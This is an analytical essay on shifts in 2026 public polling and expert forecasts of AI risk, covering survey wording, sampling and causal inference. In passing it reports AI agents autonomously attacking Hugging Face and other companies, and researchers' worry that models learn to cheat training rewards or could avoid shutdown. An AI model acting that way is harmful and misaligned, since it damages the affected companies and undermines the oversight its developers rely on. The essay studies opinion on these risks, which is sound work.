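Quinnipiac's September poll came after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". If it was about as precise as the March poll, the true change in the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was probably between a seven-point fall and a three-point rise. The break-ins and warnings together evidently did not turn many more people against AI in general.

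There are several possible explanations. People may have expected something like this, although in March 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 38% said it was developing about as fast. Many may not have followed the story. Respondents may also have been judging whether AI would help or harm them at work or at home. An attack on a company that hosts AI models has little bearing on that, even if it is alarming evidence about what AI agents might do later.

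In the same poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). This was the most quoted number of the autumn. The closest question in the March poll asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. The two polls can't show whether fear for human survival rose or fell, because the September question is narrower.

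Other single polls have the same limitation. A Politico poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction from AI. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These figures and YouGov's 45% in the spring come from different questions, so they don't form a trend.

The polls are more useful for comparing dangers within a single questionnaire. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) than of AI eliminating many jobs (65%) or of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it (62%). Hacking was the danger that the summer's events had demonstrated. The large gap between hacking and extinction suggests that most people did not treat the break-ins as proof of the worst case. But there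 is no earlier reading, so hacking might have topped the list even without those events.

Most people were also more worried about human misuse than about AI acting by itself. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. The poll followed two months of stories about agents that had attacked companies without anyone telling them to. A third is still a large share for a danger that barely existed outside laboratories a few years ago. People who chose misuse may also still worry about autonomous AI, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

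### Did opinion move after the incidents or after the warnings?

The timing of any rise in concern can help show whether the incidents or AI leaders' calls for slower development caused it. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and most of the other companies' disclosures came between then and early September. Leaders of major AI companies then called for slower development. Concern should have risen in late July and August if the incidents themselves changed people's minds, but stayed flat until September if people were waiting to hear from someone they trusted.

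The closest poll after OpenAI's announcement is in YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026), from interviews on July 25–27. In it, 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and 73% did not trust it to make ethical decisions. About two months earlier, three-quarters of respondents to another Economist/YouGov poll considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*). The comparison is rough because distrusting AI is not quite the same as thinking it incapable, but it gives no sign that concern jumped in the week after the announcement.

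Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) also covers the periods before and after the announcement, with 5,154 adults interviewed between July 5 and August 1. If the interviews were spread evenly, about 2,900 people answered before the July 21 announcement and 2,200 on or after that day. With a design effect of 1.68, comparing the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about five percentage points. The comparison would have two weaknesses. Some of the early group already knew about the intrusion, because Hugging Face had announced it a week before OpenAI took responsibility. Rutgers also used an online quota sample, in which people who answer late may differ from those who answer early.

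The next reading, 36% in Reuters/Ipsos's August poll, came about a month after OpenAI's announcement, so it should already reflect any large and lasting effect of the incident on general opinion. Reuters reports that September's 39% was the highest since March, so no earlier reading in that period was above 39%. August's figure could still have been a rise from July or no change, and only the July figure would show which.

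Reuters found in the September poll that 69% of respondents had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If the whole three-point overall rise in the negative share was real and came from these people, the negative share among them rose by about four points. Even on that assumption, the warnings changed few answers to this question. If the overall rise was seven points, the top of the confidence interval, the rise among those who followed the news would be about ten points.

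Two YouGov headlines also report rising concern in September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers interviews on September 18–21, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. The warnings may not explain the rise, because a September poll showing more concern than one from the spring or the year before is just as consistent with a rise in August.

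METR's report that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face also came out between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls. So even a clear jump between the two polls would not have shown that people were responding to who was speaking rather than to the evidence.

Several kinds of warning also overlapped. Reuters reports that a researcher left Anthropic earlier in September over the possibility that AI could become an existential threat, and that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger had put the chance of such an event within the next decade at more than 10%. A numerical estimate from someone close to the technology differs from a chief executive's general appeal for caution. A person who heard both that week would probably struggle to say which had affected them.

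The existing dates therefore can't settle the question. They slightly favour September, because the July poll shows no obvious jump and the claims of rising concern all come later. This is weak evidence that the warnings mattered more than the original incident. But the warnings were partly about the incidents, and many people may have heard of the break-ins only when a company leader or journalist explained why the break-ins were worrying.

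### Do people believe the warnings?

In Politico's polling, about half of respondents thought AI companies were sincere when they warned that their own products were dangerous, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The warnings give the second group little reason to become more worried, because a company using them to advertise how powerful its products are would issue them whether or not the products were dangerous.

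The share who believed the warnings is surprisingly high given how little Americans trust the people who made them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 24% had some or a lot. Even allowing for differences between the polls, some people who distrust AI executives must have thought the warnings were sincere.

This is less contradictory than it looks, because calling for slower development appears to go against a company's commercial interest, and people often find such statements more believable than promises. Cynics can reply that a slowdown might protect the leading companies from competitors. The half who believed the companies were sincere may not all have believed in the danger, since a sincere warning can still be mistaken.

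The public was much less divided about what should be done. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, and 73% considered safe development more important than staying ahead of other countries. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The warnings can't have created most of this demand, because 75% already wanted more regulation of AI in YouGov's spring survey. The share telling Annenberg that the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68% between the winter and the summer, which is not a significant change.

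Concern about AI risk increasingly depends on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, it was 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of the population, their 19-point rise alone would add nearly five points to the national figure.

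This seems to count against the idea that people were responding to evidence, because liberals and conservatives could read about the same break-ins. ABC News notes that Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which could have kept many conservatives from becoming more worried. But the conservative figures are from two dates more than three years apart, and national concern fell and recovered in between. Conservative concern may have done the same, in which case conservatives also became more worried after 2024.

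The party gap also existed before the summer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In YouGov's poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious. The questions differ, so the three-point increase in the gap means little, but party loyalties clearly shaped opinion before the September warnings.

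### Jobs, data centers and the midterms

Worry about jobs is the strongest rival explanation for why opinion worsened before March. The share of workers who told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30% between April 2025 and March 2026. In a mid-May CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 American adults, most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that in early June, 53% of respondents worried that AI could put jobs in their household at risk.

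Gallup found that these worries rose along with negative opinion of AI in general among adults under 30. The share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. The share who said AI did more harm than good rose 11 points, to 47%, the largest increase in any age group. Young people were the most likely to be looking for a first job, so it would make sense for them to react most strongly.

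Other results fit this explanation less well. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z and 66% of baby boomers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. But Generation Z was no more worried about AI overall, with 35% very concerned, against 39% of baby boomers. In YouGov's polling, the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industry rose from 31% in June 2025 to 41% in spring 2026, while the share concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut stayed at about 36%. People seem to have become more pessimistic about the labour market without feeling much more threatened themselves.

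Fear about jobs is therefore a plausible cause of the rise in expected everyday harm that Quinnipiac found. It is a less plausible explanation for concern about human extinction. It also can't explain a September rise unless job worries grew over the summer. The polls that show job worries growing don't show whether they did, because those polls had finished by then or report only one figure a year.

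Opposition to data centers grew faster than any of these worries, and across party lines. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centers rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. It rose most among people aged 65 and over, from 41% to 57%. The reasons are mostly practical. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% chose water use and 41% chose noise. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. Ipsos found in May that only 27% thought data centers would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their community.

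Opposition to data centers doesn't seem to have turned people against AI as a whole, at least up to July. Annenberg's panel became no more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country over the same months.

The effect of the midterm campaign is harder to separate from that of the September warnings because they happened at the same time. Candidates had reasons to talk about AI, especially where voters were fighting a data center, and campaigns usually widen differences between parties, which fits the growing gap between liberals and conservatives over extinction. But Gallup and AP-NORC both found voters more focused on the economy and healthcare before the election, so AI risk was probably not a major campaign issue for most people. Concern about everyday harm in Quinnipiac's polling also had not risen by the end of September, as it should have if the campaign had made Americans more hostile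 to AI in general.

### After September

It is unknown whether the small autumn rise lasted. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found in October that 57% of respondents called AI bad for society, but its question differs too much from the Reuters/Ipsos question to extend that series.

In the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Americans were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, with an even split between good and bad, so a bad opinion of its effect on society need not come from bad experiences with it.

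On November 5, two days after the election, YouGov again asked Americans its question about AI's effects on society (*Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?*, 2026). Comparing the result with the 46% from the spring could show whether opinion had become more negative over the whole period, but not whether concern had peaked in September and then faded. Showing that would require a September reading of the same question, preferably asked on its own, as in November, because in the spring it was part of a long survey about AI.

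## Reading the record of researchers and forecasters

Pollsters mostly ask the public how worried they are about AI, while survey teams usually ask researchers and forecasters for probabilities, which can show whether risk estimates themselves have changed. In the best-known series of surveys, AI researchers brought forward their expected date for human-level AI by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and both open letters. Yet their median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly stayed at 5%.

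### The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023

The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
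| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome: mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |

The expected date of human-level AI had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so the shift that followed is striking, but its exact size means little. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every job nearly 70 years later than every task, although machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Their answers also depended heavily on the format of the question. Researchers who were given a 50% probability and asked for a date put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who were given dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.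 Both figures were below the 37 years in the 2022 survey, so researchers did come to expect human-level AI sooner.

The constant 5% median makes opinion about risk look more stable than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while many answers change, then jump to 10% when a few more do. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% on one version, where 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and 10% on another, where 51% did.

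The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance is a more sensitive measure, and for extremely bad outcomes it fell by ten percentage points. With 559 people answering in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the drop is more than four standard errors. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two venues to six, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the drop.

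High estimates of risk therefore became less common while researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner. These changes are compatible because the question told people to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and asked about its long-term effects. Its arrival in 2047 instead of 2060 would bring any danger closer without making a bad outcome much more likely. It would leave less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise the estimate a little. Something else must have reassured people for estimates to fall, and these answers don't show what it was.

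### Do the questions produce the worry?

Some researchers think the questions in AI Impacts' surveys lead people toward alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading it, and told Scientific American that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions required people to assume that human-level AI would be built, and he argued that almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

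However, specifying how it would happen may make the answers less coherent. The version with the 10% median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, while the version with the 5% median asked about the same outcomes caused by AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause them, so the narrower question should have produced lower answers. The gap between 47% and 51% could be chance, but the results show no sign of the expected lower figure.

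Without suggesting any dangers, a team at University College London asked AI researchers in June and July 2024 to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Of the 3,718 answers, 3% were about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and aligned with human values, which overlaps with existential risk.

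O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers. It is good evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't conflict with the 5% median, which is a probability estimate. AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities. Asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario.

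The two teams also disagree about the London survey's response rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace puts it at 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, put it at 7.6%. The teams differ because they count different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%).

A low response rate is a problem if people who fear extinction are more likely to take part. To check this, AI Impacts looked only at researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so researchers already worried about AI probably didn't produce the headline figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic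 about the field's potential, which could bias the results in the other direction.

This check doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint about wording, because people who had barely thought about the subject still read the same questions, and they may be the easiest to influence. But wording that raises everyone's answer by the same amount in both years can't explain a fall between them. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. This is a more serious problem for measuring change, because estimates that people make up on the spot may not change with the evidence at all.

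AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". Without them, the series ends in October 2023, before the biological-risk safeguards, Mythos and the break-ins. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the newer survey can't fill the gap, because the two questions differ and both are about the speed of progress rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

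### Why different samples do not make a trend

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The median is five times the researchers' 5% from 2023, but the two surveys asked different groups, so the difference doesn't by itself show that expert estimates rose.

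| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–Oct 2022 | Superforecasters | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| June–Oct 2022 | AI experts | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Oct 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Feb 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

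On a graph, the expert figures would rise from 3% to 25% and then fall sharply within four months. This could happen without anyone changing their mind. The safety leaders had chosen their careers because they believed existential risk is serious, and the survey includes only those who agreed to share their answers. Their question also covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

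A survey average can change substantially when different people answer. Suppose the researchers' mean of about 16% and the safety leaders' mean of 34% came from the same question, and neither group changed its estimates. A survey with one safety leader for every nine other researchers would have a mean of about 18%. If safety leaders made up half of the next sample, the mean would be 25%. An analyst could easily mistake that seven-point rise for a reaction to the latest AI model.

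Even among the 59 leaders, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. With so few people and such wide disagreement, replacing a few attendees at the next summit could noticeably change the median.

The 2022 figures in the table are from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. They make a useful baseline because forecasters stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. However, Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' 3%, so a later median of 1% or 8% from a similar group would be only weak evidence that opinion had changed. The superforecasters' interval was narrower, at 0.10% to 0.75%.

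The tournament also shows that the timing of AI matters more when a question has a deadline. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If AI arrives earlier, something has more years to go wrong before the deadline. AI Impacts' main questions had no deadline, so news about timing should have changed its respondents' estimates less.

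### An alarming event that lowered estimates

In April and May 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

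The sceptics and the worried group hardly persuaded each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

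Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. For these three, that attention outweighed any alarm GPT-4 itself had caused.

This is a reasonable response. People could learn from GPT-4 how fast AI was improving, and from the reaction to it whether society would do anything about that progress. Someone who already expected rapid progress would learn little from the model but might learn a lot from the reaction. Going from 25% to 20% reflects only modest reassurance, since it changes the odds from 1:3 to 1:4, a likelihood ratio of 0.75.

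The same reasoning could explain why high estimates became less common in AI Impacts' surveys. By October 2023, its respondents had seen two widely publicised letters and the first moves towards regulation. Three people in a group of 11 can't establish why hundreds of researchers answered differently. But if public alarm leads governments to respond, experts have a reason to become less worried, so public concern and expert risk estimates can move in opposite directions without either group misreading the evidence.

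Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which developments before 2030 would change participants' minds most. One of the best answers was that METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

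Even so, participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Strong evidence could matter more to an individual sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks some development has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. The rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

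Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak evidence for both groups, probably because they already agreed about where the technology was going. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. A mathematical breakthrough or a longer time horizon therefore mostly confirms what both groups expected. They disagreed about what would happen after AI surpassed humans.

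The 2026 Hugging Face break-in was closer to what the sceptics had asked for, because it was a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour. But it would only partly meet their request, since it didn't necessarily show that the models could copy themselves or avoid shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be a good way to find out how much it mattered to them.

Participants also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would assume their peers had seen important new information. But people also like to agree with their friends and colleagues. Experts can follow trusted messengers just as the public does. When they do, the reaction to one event may spread through a professional community and look like many independent judgements.

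### What changed in the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids the problem of changing samples by surveying the same people repeatedly. In the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to predict the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

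| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages include only people who answered both times. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast. Another 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

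Superforecasters changed their views most, and the gap between them and the experts shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of events brought the two groups closer on AI's impact, whereas eight weeks of argument in 2023 had barely narrowed the disagreement between sceptics and worriers about risk. This suggests that evidence changes views more than debate does, though agreement about impact is probably easier to reach, and people who agree that AI will matter as much as electricity can still disagree completely about whether it could kill everyone.

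This scale measures the size of AI's impact, not its risk. A technology that cured most diseases would score highly, and so would one that caused a global disaster. When LEAP asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 70% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters' expectations of AI's impact had risen most, but they were also the most optimistic group, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.39 rise as growing fear.

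The spring survey began about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the changes could partly reflect that announcement as well as the new models and longer time horizons of the previous months. Participants still underestimated how fast AI was improving. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, which gave a typical expert on the panel good reason to raise their expectations of AI progress again.

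LEAP asked experts directly about catastrophe in its next survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10. The experts' medians of 2% and 10% by 2100 come from that survey. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The survey is a good baseline because it ended before the summer's break-ins became public, but it can't show a change until the institute asks the same people the same question again.

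Experts' written explanations help show why the 10% is not higher. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The same reasoning made three worried participants more hopeful after GPT-4. A forecaster who holds this view might lower their estimate of a catastrophe after a serious but limited accident, as long as governments respond to it.

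Many forecasters expect a serious AI accident. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore don't come from a belief that AI is harmless. The public's estimate was the lowest, even though a large share of poll respondents say they are concerned about extinction.

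### How news of faster progress changes a risk estimate

LEAP's two medians allow a rough calculation of how much someone's risk estimate should rise when AI progress turns out to be faster than they expected. Suppose only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible, and call the probability of rapid progress p. Then the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is:

risk = p × 10% + (1 − p) × 2%

If p, the chance of rapid progress, is 20%, the estimated risk is 3.6%. If a run of impressive results raises p to 40%, the estimate rises to 5.2%. Each ten-point increase in p adds 0.8 points to the estimate.

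Doubling p from 20% to 40% takes fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, but the risk estimate rises by less than half because a catastrophe is unlikely even in the rapid scenario. Someone astonished by a new model can therefore revise their forecast of AI progress substantially and still have good reason to raise their risk estimate by only one or two percentage points.

An event can also change the estimated danger in a scenario. After the Hugging Face break-in, someone might decide that rapid progress is no more likely than before but more dangerous, and raise their estimate of the risk in that scenario from 10% to 15%. With p still at 20%, their overall estimate would rise from 3.6% to 4.6%. Mathematical results and time horizons mainly affect p. Break-ins, containment failures and new laws mainly affect the danger in each scenario, though new laws should lower it.

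The calculation leaves out LEAP's middle scenario and combines medians that may come from different people, so it illustrates the arithmetic and is not the panel's actual estimate. The choice of p is also uncertain. LEAP's nearest figure, 23%, is the share of panellists that the average expert expects to say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fits best. This differs from the probability of rapid progress, since someone could be certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its own wording after critics pointed out the difference.

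### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are more common than estimates of catastrophe, and people update them more often. Grace and colleagues cite figures from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The site's median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly what people can across many fields, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, cutting the expected wait from 16 years to six. The site's forecasters change over time, so part of the shift may come from new forecasters.

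Metaculus also has questions about human extinction and global catastrophe, but these are less useful as a record of risk estimates. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to reward correct forecasts, so forecasters who care about their scores have little reason to give extinction a high probability, whatever they believe. This is less of a problem for timeline questions, since most of them should eventually be scored.

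Small groups of forecasters often explain their changes in more detail. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

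METR's time horizons had the most influence. Both forecasters had thought that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its method and tested new models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon that such a system would need from three years to one. They also mentioned the fast-growing revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, and gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. The group's next update made its dates only slightly earlier.

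Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave similar reasons in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. Several models in a row had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and AI had completed software projects that would take people months or years, including some that Greenblatt ran personally. The post also lists evidence for slower progress, including that AI's judgement is often poor and is improving more slowly than its other abilities.

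These forecasters cited evidence of what AI can do, not incidents such as a chatbot's insults or a wrong answer about Kenya. That supports the view that specialists respond to evidence rather than to embarrassing incidents, at least when they forecast dates. It is weaker evidence about how they estimate risk. Even among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected human-level AI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

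### Individual changes of mind

In September 2026, several prominent researchers said publicly that they were very worried about AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November, according to Forbes Australia, Christiano described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This sounds like an increase, but neither phrase includes a probability, and a person's wording can vary from one occasion to the next.

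Numerical estimates can also be hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the same autumn. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of these figures would not be meaningful because they differ in time frame and conditions.

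Statements like these are more useful as accounts of causes. Christiano worries that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat. This worry fits the Hugging Face case and is a reason to change the estimate of danger within a scenario as well as the date.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a different reason for changing his mind. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. This forecast is about timing, so it is only indirect evidence about his estimate of risk.

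The largest collection of reasons comes from people inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. One signatory, Dawn Song, works closely with dangerous-capability evaluations and was affected by them. She pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

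Another signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that AI had surprised her every few months in recent years, no matter how often she updated her predictions. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is always surprised in the same direction should suspect that they are updating too little. Chan's comment suggests that even experts who follow AI closely may raise their expectations too slowly. If so, some of their alarm in 2026 was a delayed response to earlier evidence, and attributing all of it to the latest event would overstate that event's effect.

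Testimony overrepresents people who changed their minds dramatically, because those whose estimates stayed the same usually don't write about it. People may also sincerely name the most memorable event as the cause when their opinion had been changing for months. Public statements also influence each other, especially in a small field where people treat their colleagues' opinions as evidence.

Predictions about other people's reactions are weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed national-security practitioners about AI in 2026, before the loss-of-control incidents. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results. She also notes that many respondents had already needed to update their predictions in the preceding months. She may well be right about the incidents, but only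 a second survey of the same people could show it.

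## Testing what caused a shift

Swiss adults became less accepting of AI between early 2022 and the summer of 2023. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares 1,514 people surveyed in January and February 2022 with 1,488 surveyed 17 months later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but so was GPT-4, and the same period included the Bing chatbot's threats and both open letters. Russia also invaded Ukraine, which could have made people more pessimistic in general, including about technology.

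To show that one of these events caused the change, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the event. They can't observe this, but they can estimate it by showing information to a randomly chosen part of a sample, questioning the same people before and after they hear something, or comparing people who answered a survey just before unexpected news with others who answered just after. Each method depends on an assumption that can fail.

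### Randomly assigned information

If chance alone decides who reads about a danger, readers and non-readers should be alike on average in every other way. A difference in their answers too large to be chance must then come from the reading, provided the groups differ only in what the researcher wants to study. That condition fails if more people drop out of one group than another, or if the texts differ in several ways at once.

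*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

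The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. These ratings are not quite risk estimates, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can think AI capable of a catastrophe without expecting it to happen.

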